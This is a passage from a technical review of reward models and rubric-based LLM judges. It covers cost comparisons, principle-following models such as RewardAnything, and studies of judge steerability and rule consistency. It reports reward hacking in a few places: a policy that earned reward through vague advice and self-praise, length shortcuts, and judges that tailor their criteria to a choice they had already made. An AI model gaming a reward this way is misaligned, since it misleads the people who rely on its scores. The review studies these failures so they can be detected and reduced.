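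The work required a modest amount of human labelling. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 each. In total, they produced roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels for at most about $80,000. Some of the annotators were authors who worked unpaid, and a company that needs cardiologists to do the labelling can expect to pay far more per label.

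### Do labels capture what a rubric leaves out?

One Skywork comparison fits the argument about standards that people can't put into words. Liu, Zeng and colleagues combined the language models they had used for labelling into a voting judge. Their best scalar model scored 79.8 on a benchmark of human votes between chatbot answers, compared with 75.7 for the voting judge. On a companion benchmark with verifiable answers, the voting judge scored higher, at 89.6 to 87.2. Training helped more where the right choice was a matter of taste. But the comparison did not include a judge with a rubric learned from such votes, which might have closed some of the gap.

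Another experiment suggests the opposite. Liu, Zeng and colleagues varied the information and tools annotators had, then measured how much the resulting labels improved a starting model that scored 71.0. Labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two answers added 0.4 points. Labels made with the notes and guidelines added 1.1 points, and those made under the full protocol, which included search engines and other tools, added 3.2. Most of the benefit came from written guidance and checked facts. If labels mainly contributed unspoken judgment, the first group's labels should have helped more.

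These annotators were trained, but they weren't specialists in every subject they labelled. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about experts who can recognise a better explanation but can't say why, as a doctor might. The argument remains plausible for those experts, and I know of no direct test in this work that settles it.

### A specialist case: science and medicine

In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026), Xie, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned judges to grade science answers. They used 1,500 questions, each with two answers and a rubric of 6 to 11 criteria. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, labelled whether each answer met each criterion. The researchers trained the judges on 1,000 questions and kept 200 for development and 300 for testing.

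They also tried a lighter kind of training, called a probe, which changes only a small linear classifier. A frozen language model processes the question, the answer and one criterion without writing a verdict. The classifier takes the model's internal state at the last token, a long list of numbers, and outputs the probability that the answer meets the criterion.

| Qwen3 backbone | Written verdict, original weights | Written verdict, fine-tuned | Probe, original weights |
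|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.413 | 0.607 | 0.793 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.443 | 0.708 | 0.835 |
| 4 billion | 0.496 | 0.673 | 0.851 |
| 8 billion | 0.609 | 0.642 | 0.864 |

The scores are macro-F1, which has a maximum of 1 and gives equal weight to criteria that were met and criteria that were not. Fine-tuning improved the written verdicts at every model size, and the fine-tuned 1.7-billion-parameter judge beat the 8-billion-parameter judge that had not been fine-tuned. All the judges had the criteria in their prompts, so a written standard alone was not enough. However, the target was GPT-4o's reading of each criterion, so the fine-tuned judges may have partly learned GPT-4o's habits.

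Probing showed that the frozen models already contained much of the information needed to grade the answers, although their written verdicts did not reflect it. This weakens the argument that a frozen judge lacks the necessary knowledge. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the probe needed only 100 training questions to reach 0.805. A developer whose judge fails at a criterion should therefore check whether a probe can recover the answer before concluding that the model needs to learn more about the subject.

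Xie, Zhao and colleagues also compared probes trained on science with probes trained on medicine. Specialising clearly helped on individual medical criteria, where the medical probe scored 0.782 and the science probe 0.718. But when the program combined the criteria into one score per answer, the science probe agreed more closely with GPT-4o. Its scores had a correlation of 0.789 with GPT-4o's and an average error of 0.091, compared with 0.620 and 0.140 for the medical probe. A policy trains on the combined score, so better accuracy on individual criteria does not guarantee a better reward.

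### What a score costs

One pass through a model takes about 2 × P × T operations, where P is the number of parameters and T the number of tokens, a standard estimate that *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) also uses. Suppose the fine-tuned reward model and the rubric-based judge each have 8 billion parameters, and the prompt and answer together have 1,000 tokens. The judge also reads a 500-token rubric, writes 500 tokens per verdict and votes five times.

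| Method | Tokens processed per answer | Operations per answer | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | 1,000 | 16 trillion | 1 |
| Judge, one verdict | 2,000 | 32 trillion | 2 |
| Judge, five verdicts, input processed once | 4,000 | 64 trillion | 4 |
| Judge, five verdicts, input processed each time | 10,000 | 160 trillion | 10 |

The difference in time can be larger, because a judge generates its tokens one at a time while a scalar model processes the whole answer in parallel. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites one comparison in which scalar models took 18.7 seconds per 1,000 samples and generative models took 92.5. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) compared the two approaches for choosing among answers to competition mathematics problems. Methods that used a scoring model did better at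 every time limit below 22.5 minutes, although that threshold depends on the models and the number of verdicts.

Scalar scoring takes little compute. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) estimates that CodeScaler-8B, a reward model for code, scored 42,496 programs in two to three GPU-hours. At that rate, a million programs would take about 50 to 70 GPU-hours.

Fine-tuning has an upfront cost, but little of it is compute. Training on an answer takes roughly three times as much compute as scoring it, or 48 trillion operations here. The five-vote judge uses that much more compute per answer than the fine-tuned model, even when it processes its input only once. A model fine-tuned on 10,000 pairs (20,000 answers) would therefore recover its training compute after scoring about 20,000 answers. The labels are the greater expense, and would cost $1,000 to $7,000 at Skywork's rates, or more with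 specialists.

The probe narrows the gap between scalar models and judges that read a rubric. Xie, Zhao and colleagues trained a policy on science questions with a 1.7-billion-parameter probe as the reward, then repeated the run with an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote its verdicts. The probe used 2.33 hours of judging time and the written judge used 24.98, or 10.7 times as much. The full runs differed much less, at about 8.9 and 11.2 hours, because judging ran in parallel and the rest of training took just as long with either reward.

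The policy's score rose from 0.232 to 0.643 with the probe and to 0.594 with the written judge. That comparison is biased towards the probe because GPT-4o both supplied its training labels and graded the final policies, while the written judge wasn't trained on those labels. The time saving doesn't depend on which model did the grading. Labelling the 500 answers used to train and tune the probe cost about $2.43.

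A probe needs one pass per criterion. With 7.5 criteria, the average in the science dataset, and 1,100 tokens per pass, the 1.7-billion-parameter probe would use about 28 trillion operations per answer. That is less than twice what the 8-billion-parameter scalar model uses, and developers can still change the criteria. Compute use therefore counts against judges that write long verdicts, but much less against rubrics themselves.

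### Learning shortcuts such as length

The main objection to fine-tuning is that preference labels don't record why an answer was preferred, so a reward model can learn shortcuts. For instance, if the preferred answers in the training data tend to be longer, the model can reduce its loss by favouring length.

Supporters of fine-tuning reply that better data reduces these shortcuts, and the Skywork results support this. RM-Bench includes hard pairs in which the worse answer has the more attractive style. An earlier Skywork model built on Llama-3.1-8B ranked 49.3% of them correctly, which is about chance. The new model with the same backbone reached 86.5%, and the version with reversed pairs reached 93.5%. The new Qwen3-8B model scored only 70.1% on hard pairs, compared with 91.9% on easy ones, so the same data left a substantial bias in a different backbone.

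Xie and colleagues, who developed the rubric learned from 70 pairs, argue that the problem carries over to policies. They compared a policy trained on Skywork's preferences with one trained on preferences from their rubric-guided judge. They used Arena-Hard, a test that reports win rates with and without an adjustment for style. The adjustment raised the rubric-trained policy's win rate from 54.2% to 57.0% but lowered the Skywork-trained policy's from 55.1% to 50.3%, which they take as a sign that the Skywork-trained policy relied on long answers.

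But the untrained policy fell further under the same adjustment, from 51.3% to 42.8%. Training with Skywork therefore improved the adjusted result by 7.5 points and made the drop smaller. The evidence for a length bias is stronger on AlpacaEval, another test, where controlling for length raised the untrained policy's win rate by 2.7 points but lowered the Skywork-trained policy's by 3.3. Xie and colleagues took the Skywork results from earlier work and call the reward model only "Skywork", so those results may not apply to the V2 models. The rubric-trained policy still scored higher on both adjusted measures, by 6.7 points on Arena-Hard and 0.7 on AlpacaEval.

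## The case for training a model once to follow any rubric

Rewriting a rubric works only if the judge applies the new text, and fine-tuning has to be repeated whenever the standard changes. Developers can instead train the weights once on many different rubrics, so that the model learns to apply whichever one it receives. They then specialise it by text alone, so a company with ten departments would keep one reward model and write ten rubrics.

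Language models trained on many kinds of instructions got better at following instructions they had never seen. Supporters expect reward models trained on many principles to get better at applying new ones in the same way. The training data must include cases where the better answer depends on the principle. Otherwise, a model can do well in training without using the principle.

### SALMON, an early version

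*SALMON* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) built a scalar reward model that received a list of principles along with the prompt and the answer, and its score was meant to depend on those principles. In Constitutional AI, the principles had shaped only the training labels.

Sun and colleagues made the labels by having a language model compare two answers under each principle separately. They measured how strongly a principle favoured one answer by the gap between the log-probabilities the model gave to (A) and (B), averaged over both orders of the answers. They then drew a random set of principles, reversed some of them, and let the principle with the largest gap decide the label. Reversing a principle can reverse the label for the same two answers, so a reward model that ignored the principles would get many of these cases wrong.

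While training a policy with this model, Sun and colleagues noticed that the policy was earning reward by giving high-level advice instead of concrete solutions, praising its own answers, and adding examples nobody had asked for. They wrote a principle against each behaviour and kept using the same reward model, instead of collecting new human comparisons as is usual. The finished policy scored 7.37 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a chat test graded by GPT-4, up from 6.91 before this training. Llama-2-Chat, which Meta had trained with more than a million human comparisons, scored 6.88.

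The principles only partly replaced human labels. Before it was given any principles, the reward model had trained on 160,000 human comparisons from Anthropic and 160,000 more from another public dataset.

### RewardAnything

SALMON left open how well a reward model follows principles unlike those in its training. To test this, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) wrote 200 principles for *RewardAnything* about the content, structure, tone, logic and style of an answer. They used 150 for training and kept 50 for testing. One principle favours answers that gently tease the user while correcting a misconception.

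They built the training data in four steps:

1. Several language models answer a prompt, each with an instruction to follow the principle.
2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each score the answers from 1 to 5 for how well they follow the principle, and rank them.
3. A program finds the longest sequence of answers whose order enough of the four judges support, for example three of them.
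4. The program adds the remaining answers to the end of the list.

This produced about 4,000 ranked lists, equivalent to 173,000 preference pairs. Nobody checked them by hand. Because of the fourth step, an answer can rank last when the judges disagreed about it, even if no judge thought it was the worst.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on these lists with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. For each list, the model writes 20 evaluations, each with some reasoning, a score for every answer and a ranking. A formula grades each evaluation against the agreed scores and ranking, and training then compares it with the rest of its group:

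advantage = (grade − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes evaluations with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The model generates its own reasoning, and training reinforces whatever leads to accurate rankings, so nobody has to write ideal reasoning for it to copy.

The grade is 85% accuracy and 15% format. The accuracy part penalises serious mistakes more than small ones. For example, if three answers have agreed scores of 5, 2 and 1, swapping the top two lowers the grade more than swapping the bottom two. A score close to the agreed one earns partial credit.

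The trained model ranks a whole list of answers in one call. If a policy produces ten answers to every prompt, ranking them by comparing pairs can take 45 calls per prompt.

An example published with the model shows both its skill and its limits. The model used the teasing principle to score four answers to a request for the perfect strategy for stealing a PlayStation. It gave 5 and 4 to two playful answers that discouraged theft, 2 to a playful answer that listed tools for the theft, and 1 to a serious refusal. But the ranking it wrote alongside these scores contradicted them by placing the refusal above the answer that listed tools.

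### Results on unfamiliar principles

Yu and colleagues built a benchmark, RABench, from the other 50 principles, using prompts from RewardBench and labels from the same four judges. Two people then checked each ranking, and the benchmark includes only the 1,002 rankings (31,806 pairs) that both accepted.

| Model | Type | Accuracy on RABench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | General model used as a judge | 82.5 |
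| RewardAnything-8B | Judge trained to follow principles | 81.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | General model used as a judge | 80.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General model used as a judge | 72.8 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | Scalar reward model | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | RewardAnything's untrained backbone | 71.3 |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | Scalar reward model | 64.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar reward model | 63.0 |

Training raised accuracy by 10.6 points on principles the model had never seen and brought an 8-billion-parameter model nearly level with GPT-4.1. This is the main evidence that following principles is a general skill that a model can learn once.

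Some of RewardAnything's gain may come from learning the shared preferences of the four models that labelled both the training lists and the test lists. The human checkers could reject a ranking but did not write their own. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also had the advantage of being labellers, although Gemini 2.5 Pro scored almost ten points lower.

The scalar models' results provide little evidence about fine-tuning, because their developers never trained them to read principles and nobody fine-tuned them on examples of the 50 standards in the test. The more informative result is that one of them tied with Qwen3-8B, which can read the principle. A model can apparently do fairly well on RABench by picking the answer that is better in general.

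### What the ablations show

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a system to measure how much that part contributes. Yu and colleagues report these on RABench:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full model | 81.9 |
| No reward for format | 78.5 |
| Credit only for exact matches | 78.2 |
| No written reasoning when scoring | 73.9 |
| Training on pairs instead of lists | 73.2 |
| Untrained backbone | 71.3 |
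| No principles in training or testing | 67.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning instead of GRPO | 62.3 |

Giving the model the principles raises its accuracy by 14.5 percentage points. But a version given no principles still ranks 67.4% of pairs correctly. Guessing would give about 50%, so this version keeps more than half of the full model's lead over guessing. Differences in general quality between the answers probably explain much of this. The answers may also reveal the principle, since a list full of jokes suggests that the principle asked for humour. Testing the same answers under different principles would avoid both problems.

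The supervised version learned from the same 4,000 lists and scored nine points lower than the model it started from. Yu and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning tends to make the model memorise, while GRPO helps it generalise.

In *R3*, Anugraha, Tang and colleagues (2025) used supervised fine-tuning to train judges that take any rubric as input, and it worked well. They drew examples from 45 public sources and paired each example with a rubric. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, wrote out its reasoning and a score for each one, and they kept the roughly 14,000 examples where the score was correct. Training on these raised Qwen3-8B's RM-Bench score from 72.4 to 81.4.

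When Anugraha and colleagues left the reasoning out of the training data for a 14-billion-parameter version, its RM-Bench score fell from 83.5 to 71.2. The untrained model scored 81.5, so training on verdicts without reasoning lowered the score by about ten points, much like the loss in RewardAnything's supervised version. The cause was probably the same, because the RewardAnything lists contained scores and rankings but no reasoning. If so, the problem is teaching a model to give bare verdicts, and supervised fine-tuning could still be a good way to teach it to follow rubrics.

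R3 is weaker evidence on whether such a model follows a new rubric. Its rubrics for paired answers came from templates with three wordings, so the RM-Bench gain mostly reflects better judging in general. On FeedbackBench, which tests scoring against a rubric, the rank correlation with the reference scores rose only from 0.67 to 0.71.

### Training a policy from one written principle

Yu and colleagues also used RewardAnything to train a policy. They wrote one safety principle, outside the original 200, with several goals in order of priority. The policy should refuse harmful requests, avoid refusing harmless ones, and turn down unsafe requests gently while suggesting alternatives. They then trained Qwen3-8B on 2,000 prompts with RewardAnything's scores as the only reward, without collecting preference pairs or retraining the reward model.

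For comparison, they trained the same policy on the same prompts with a Skywork reward model. On XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that look unsafe, the RewardAnything policy refused slightly fewer harmless requests than the Skywork policy or the original model. It still refused most unsafe requests, and more of its refusals were sympathetic and offered alternatives. GPT-4.1 also preferred the RewardAnything policy's general answers on MT-Bench.

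The case study shows that a page of text or less can replace a preference dataset for a fairly subtle goal, but not that the special training was necessary. The Skywork model had never learned to use a written principle, so it was bound to be worse at rewarding gentle refusals. A more useful comparison would use GPT-4.1, or Qwen3-8B without the special training, as the reward model and give it the same principle. GPT-4.1 also helped label RewardAnything's training data, so its preference on MT-Bench is not independent.

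A rubric's wording matters even when the model has been trained to follow rubrics. On the hard pairs in RM-Bench, RewardAnything scored 82.5 when the principle told it to consider only accuracy, and notably worse when the principle gave length and accuracy equal importance. Yu and colleagues advise users to say which goal takes priority when two conflict, because a bare list of goals sometimes worked less well than a vague request for good answers.

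### An outside check, and a cheaper design

*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from NVIDIA, compared RewardAnything with its own method and corrected RewardAnything's overall RM-Bench score from 86.4 to 83.1. The original figure averaged over individual samples instead of over the four domains. The same correction lowers the score of Qwen3-8B without RewardAnything's training from 75.0 to about 71.3, so the training still adds about 12 points.

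A more serious weakness is that RewardAnything's accuracy on JudgeBench depended on the order of the answers. It chose the better answer 77.1% of the time when that answer came first, but 65.1% when it came second. It was right in both orders on 62.6% of pairs.

Wang and colleagues avoid this by scoring one answer at a time against one principle. They started from about 40,000 prompts with written feedback from human annotators, and had a language model extract yes-or-no judgments from the feedback. For example, a remark that some code lacked inline comments became the principle "includes inline comments" with the label "no". They kept a principle only if all the annotators of that answer had raised something similar, which left 1,414 distinct principles.

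A 70-billion-parameter Llama model then learned to predict "Yes" or "No" for each answer and principle. The reward is:

reward = log P(Yes) − log P(No)

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.8 and "No" 0.2, the reward is about 1.39. The model generates a single token and takes less than 0.1 seconds per task, compared with more than ten seconds for judges that write out their reasoning.

Wang and colleagues also trained a Bradley-Terry model on similar data, which makes this one of the closest comparisons between learning to follow principles and learning preferences directly:

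| Model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on many principles, principle chosen to suit each test category | 83.6 | 76.3 |
| Trained on many principles, tested only with "accuracy of information" | 81.9 | 70.9 |
| Trained on one principle, "helpfulness" | 79.9 | 71.4 |
| Bradley-Terry model | 78.5 | 68.9 |

Training on many principles helped even when the model later used only one, at least on RM-Bench. Choosing a suitable principle for each category helped further. However, about 95% of the principles had no more than three words, and many were single words such as "clarity". Success with such short principles doesn't show that the model could apply a detailed rubric, such as a refund policy with exceptions.

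The NVIDIA team also built PrincipleBench, with 487 pairs of answers that people had labelled on seven principles such as accuracy, clarity and lack of repetition. Their principle-following scalar model scored 91.6, RewardAnything 73.5 and R3 67.2. The Bradley-Terry model scored 89.5 without reading the principles, so on most pairs the answer that satisfies the principle must also be the better answer overall. The benchmark therefore measures how reliably a model judges more than whether it follows the stated principle, which makes the two low scores weak evidence against training once for any rubric. RewardAnything and R3 also had to pick the right answer whichever order the two were shown in, while a model that scores each answer separately is unaffected by order.

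### Letting the model write the principles

A model that can follow any rubric still needs someone to write one. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, trained a model called DeepSeek-GRM to write its own rubric for each query. It reads the query and the answers, writes principles to suit them, critiques each answer against those principles, and scores it from 1 to 10. They trained the model to do this after finding that GPT-4o gained nothing from principles it wrote for itself.

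In the first of two training stages, the model judges each example several times. The researchers discard wrong judgments and any examples the model gets right every time, then fine-tune the model on the remaining judgments. If the model keeps getting an example wrong, they can reveal the right answer in the prompt and keep the resulting judgment, though the reasoning in these judgments sometimes contains shortcuts.

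The second stage trains the model with GRPO. For a query with several answers, the reward is +1 if the model scores the best answer strictly higher than all the others, and −1 otherwise. The reward doesn't measure the quality of the principles, but the model writes the principles and the scores in the same output, so training makes principles that tend to lead to correct scores more likely.

The 27-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-GRM averaged 69.9 across four sets of reward-model tests, and 67.5 when it didn't write principles first. A Bradley-Terry model with the same backbone averaged 68.6. DeepSeek-GRM can write different principles each time, so repeated runs bring in new considerations. Adding up the scores from 32 runs raised its average to 71.0. Using a second model to predict which judgments were correct, and keeping only the half it rated highest, raised the average to 72.8.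 Both methods require 32 times as much judging as a single run.

DeepSeek-GRM suits a developer who wants a good general reward and has no particular standard in mind. It is less useful to a company that already has one because, as Wang and colleagues point out, users cannot substitute their own principles when it scores. The labels in its training data determine what its principles reward. *AdaPRA* (2026) offers a compromise for AI agents that carry out data-science tasks. Its judge receives a rubric, which it can revise, and evaluates the agent's whole sequence of actions.

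### Training the rubric writer and the judge together

*OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses one model to write a rubric for each prompt and another to apply it. To make training examples, a language model compared a preferred answer with a rejected one and listed the hard rules in the request and the broader principles that separated the two answers. The researchers discarded any rubric that did not lead the same model to choose the preferred answer, then fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3-8B on the remaining examples.

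Without training, Qwen3-8B averaged 58.9 across the benchmarks when it wrote rubrics and applied them, while the trained pair averaged 68.5. On medical questions from HealthBench, a pair trained on science and medical data scored 68.3 and the untrained model scored 51.8. Liu, Xu and colleagues take this as evidence for training on the domain, which would count against training once for everything. But the untrained model also had no practice at writing and applying rubrics. Comparing the medical pair with a pair trained only on general rubrics would show how much of the 16.5-point gain came from the medical data.

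In the Rubric-ARM paper, *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that a frozen rubric writer and a frozen judge cannot adapt to a domain or to people's preferences within it. They also think training the two separately, as OpenRubrics does, leaves them poorly matched.

The method starts with supervised training, then alternates between training the judge and training the rubric writer. The judge trains on the current writer's rubrics and is rewarded for choosing the labelled answer and for checking every criterion. The judge's weights then stay fixed while the writer trains, and the writer is rewarded when its rubric leads the judge to the labelled answer. Training the judge first matters because an unreliable judge gives the writer a noisy signal. Reversing the order lowered the average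 score from 74.8 to 72.4. A later version of the OpenRubrics pair averaged 70.1 on the same tests.

Rubric-ARM's results partly support training a model once. Xu and colleagues trained it on general data, and it scored 63.2 on a creative-writing benchmark outside that data, compared with 60.3 for the OpenRubrics pair. Neither score is high, so a domain with unusual standards may still need its own examples.

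All these methods check the final choice more closely than the steps that led to it. This lets a model write sensible criteria and then fill in each verdict to match the answer it already prefers, as *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes. The rubric then appears to explain the choice but has no effect on it. *CE-RM* (2026) makes the criteria harder to tailor by having the model write them from the query before it sees an answer, and *EnGRICH* (2026) draws reusable criteria from human-written critiques. To check the individual verdicts, *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* trains a separate model to judge one criterion at a time without seeing the main model's final choice. It then freezes the separate model and rewards the main model for agreeing with it.

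## Does the reward change as the text says it should?

An edit to a rubric should change the scores it targets as intended and leave the others unchanged. Ordinary accuracy cannot show whether this happens, because even on RABench, RewardAnything ranked about two thirds of pairs correctly when given no principle.

Suppose the customer-service department adds a rule that favours short answers. The judge might still rank the long answer first. It might follow the rule but apply its own preferences to anything the rule doesn't cover. Or it might follow the rule but also give less weight to accuracy, which the department didn't ask for.

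### Does the ranking flip when the criterion flips?

Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EVALUESTEER*, measured steerability with simulated users. Each user has the values of a real World Values Survey respondent and preferences about an answer's length, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth. GPT-4o wrote two answers with opposite positions to each of 24 questions on subjects such as religion and immigration, then rewrote them in contrasting styles. The reward model reads a description of the user and has to pick the answer that suits them. The right choice for one user can be wrong for another, so a model that ignores the description cannot do well.

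Ghate and colleagues combined 18 value profiles, 16 style profiles and pairs of answers to make 165,888 comparisons. They ran these on four general models acting as judges (GPT-4.1-Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B) and on two scalar reward models from Skywork. The best model chose correctly 42% of the time with no description of the user and about 75% of the time with a full one, compared with 50% for guessing.

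A full description has about 200 statements about values and four about style, most of them irrelevant to the question at hand. When the text contained only the relevant statements, accuracy was over 99%, about 25 points higher than with the full description. Ghate and colleagues had kept only the conversations in which GPT-4.1 chose correctly from the relevant statements alone, so a score near 100% was largely guaranteed. The gap suggests that models can apply a preference but have trouble finding it among others, though some of it may arise because the six models tested were weaker than GPT-4.1, which was not among them.

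Asking judges to write out their reasoning before choosing added five to six points for GPT-4.1-Mini and two to four for Qwen2.5-7B when the text described the user's values, but nothing for Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama-3.1-8B. Ghate and colleagues had switched off Gemini's thinking and capped its output, which may explain why it didn't improve.

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests flipping more directly. Zhou and Li had language models write four answers to a request in clearly different styles, and then four new versions of the request, each of which makes a different answer the best one. In an item about armed robbery, one version asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation to give teenagers at a safety workshop. The four answers stay the same, so a model with any fixed ranking of them would get exactly half of the pairs right and pick the best answer a quarter of the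 time.

Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models on 1,097 such items. They also paraphrased each request twice to see whether the ranking of the four answers stayed the same.

| Reward model | Pairs correct | Best of four | Same ranking for all phrasings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any fixed ranking | 50.0 | 25.0 | 100.0 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B, scalar | 70.0 | 49.2 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four together | 69.8 | 49.3 | 16.3 |
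| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four together | 67.8 | 46.8 | 10.1 |
| Qwen3-235B, scoring one answer at a time | 58.1 | 34.6 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, scoring one answer at a time | 52.5 | 29.2 | 42.3 |

The best models respond to the stated preference but pick the right answer only about half the time. Incorrect labels may explain some of these errors, since language models wrote both the requests and the answers, and people checked only a fifth of the items.

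The scalar model's result counts against the argument that only judges can follow text. Its input includes the user's request but no rubric, and it matched a judge almost 30 times its size. Marking the department in the prompt, one of the workarounds for a scalar model, can therefore have some effect without retraining. But RMGAP states its preferences within a natural request, and a scalar model may respond less to a separate list of rules.

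The scalar model was also much more consistent when only the wording of the request changed. When Qwen3-235B ranked the four answers together, it produced the same ranking for all three phrasings only 16% of the time, so rewording a rubric without changing its meaning could change the rewards. The consistency measure is strict, since a single swap among the four answers counts as a failure, but a model that ignored the request would score 100.

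### How much do the right criteria help?

Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek, who trained a model to write its own principles, first tested how much principles matter to a judge that hasn't been trained to use them. GPT-4o wrote principles and scored the answers with them four times for each test question. The researchers kept the principles that had led to the correct result. They then compared using no principles, principles the judge wrote itself, and the filtered principles.

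| Judge | Test | No principles | Its own principles | Filtered principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Hard chat | 76.1 | 75.9 | 77.8 |
| GPT-4o | Instruction following | 56.0 | 55.6 | 57.5 |
| Gemma-2-27B | Hard chat | 59.1 | 64.0 | 68.0 |
| Gemma-2-27B | Instruction following | 56.1 | 55.8 | 57.3 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that self-written principles barely improve performance and filtered ones improve it significantly. The first conclusion holds in three of the four rows. The exception is Gemma, an open model from Google, which gained almost five points on hard chat from its own principles. The second conclusion also depends mostly on Gemma's hard chat result, where filtered principles added nearly nine points, compared with less than two everywhere else.

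The filter also used the correct answers to the test questions. A developer with a new question has no such answer, so these gains are closer to an upper limit than to what a developer should expect. The limit is low for GPT-4o, which still got more than a fifth of the hard chat pairs wrong with principles that had passed the filter. Good criteria matter, and some model-written rubrics even lower accuracy, but criteria explain only a small part of what a strong judge gets right or wrong on these tests.

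### Does the model's own taste leak through?

EVALUESTEER also measured the models' preferences when they were given no information about the user. All six leaned towards secular answers, such as ones that gave little importance to God or national pride. Most favoured long, formal and difficult text, although Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred concise answers.

Describing the user reduced but did not remove the effect of these values. Accuracy was only one to two points higher for users with secular values than for the others, so the secular leaning explains little of the remaining error. Warmth was about three points harder to steer than the other styles.

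A much larger bias appeared when a user's values and style preferences conflicted. The models had to choose between an answer that matched the user's values in a style they disliked and one that matched their style but not their values. The description included both preferences without saying which mattered more. On average, the models chose the answer with the right style about 66% of the time and the one with the right values about 34%. The gap was widest for the Skywork model built on Qwen3-8B, at 46.6 points. Ghate and colleagues repeated the test with four statements each about values and style, in case 200 statements about values had been too many for the models to process, and the bias remained.

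Either choice followed part of the text, so the models did not exactly disobey it. The text did not rank the two preferences, and the models chose according to their own taste. Ghate and colleagues got better accuracy when they stated which preference came first, much as Yu and colleagues advise for RewardAnything. A judge's taste can affect the result most when the rubric leaves the relative weight of its criteria to the judge, as many rubrics do. Explicit aggregation fixes those weights, although the judge's taste can still affect the individual scores.

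### Does adding a rule change how the others are applied?

A user asks a chatbot whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old. The chatbot replies that it generally is, gives a dose, and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5, a recent Anthropic model, judged that this reply broke a rule against regulated advice. When the same rule appeared in a set of 57, the model judged that the reply broke none of them.

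Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, found that this happens often. They used 57 simplified rules from the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, and 500 conversations. Their six judges were Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-OSS-120B, Gemma-4-31B, Olmo-3-32B and Muse-Glimmer-30B. Each judge checked every rule in a separate call and also checked the whole set at once. It answered yes (1), unsure (0.5) or no (0) to whether the reply broke the rules. Breaking any rule breaks the set, so a judge is inconsistent when:

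verdict on the whole set ≠ highest verdict on any single rule

Inconsistency affected roughly 10% to 30% of conversations with two rules and 40% to 80% with all 57. Depending on the judge, 65% to 79% of the rules got significantly different verdicts in the full set than alone, and almost all of those rules were judged more leniently in the full set.

When Liao and colleagues made the judges list a verdict for every rule before the overall one, the overall verdict almost always matched the list. The verdicts on the individual rules had changed, so the judges were not simply failing to add up their findings.

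Some of the growth with the size of the rule set would happen even if other rules in the prompt didn't affect the judge. If a judge wrongly reports a violation in 1% of separate checks, and these errors are independent, 57 checks will produce at least one false alarm in about 44% of conversations. The comparison of individual rules doesn't have this problem, so it is the stronger evidence that other rules do affect a judge.

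The study has no correct answers to compare with, so it is less clear which verdict is right. Many of the largest shifts were on rules such as "Be creative" and "Be warm". A judge given only one of these rules may mark down a serious medical answer, and may be right to stop doing so once it is given the others. Shifts are harder to defend on rules meant as firm limits. In one case, a chatbot urged a slightly drunk passenger to take the wheel from her drunker husband. GPT-OSS-120B judged that this broke the rule against encouraging illegal behaviour when given that rule alone, but not when given all 57 rules.

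The Model Spec ranks its rules in five levels, but the main experiment left the levels out. Adding them back lowered inconsistency for three of the six judges, raised it for two and made no significant difference for the other. Even when Liao and colleagues counted missed violations only for rules at the top level, every judge was inconsistent on at least 20% of conversations.

Researchers at Peking University and Tencent found the same problem with ordinary rubrics in *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026). They compared verdicts on medical conversations when a judge read one criterion at a time and when it read up to ten together. Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways on 89% of criteria, but all its verdicts matched on only 36% of conversations. A few changes per rubric are enough to alter most total scores. Random variation does not explain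 this, because the judges gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time when the researchers repeated a test unchanged. Reordering the criteria was enough to change some verdicts.

### Which remedies work?

Liao and colleagues first tried to improve the judge's instructions. One prompt encouraged the judge to consider each rule in turn, and a stricter one required a written verdict on every rule. The stricter prompt reduced inconsistency for Olmo, GPT-OSS and GPT-5.6 Luna but increased it for Muse-Glimmer and Claude Haiku 5.5. A developer therefore can't assume such a prompt will help a particular judge without testing it.

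Training worked better. Liao and colleagues trained Gemma-4-31B with GRPO and rewarded it when its verdict on the whole set of rules matched what its verdicts on the individual rules had implied before training. Inconsistency on new conversations fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. Training changed 36.4% of the judge's verdicts on the whole set but only 3.7% of its verdicts on individual rules. The trained judge also wrote longer reasoning.

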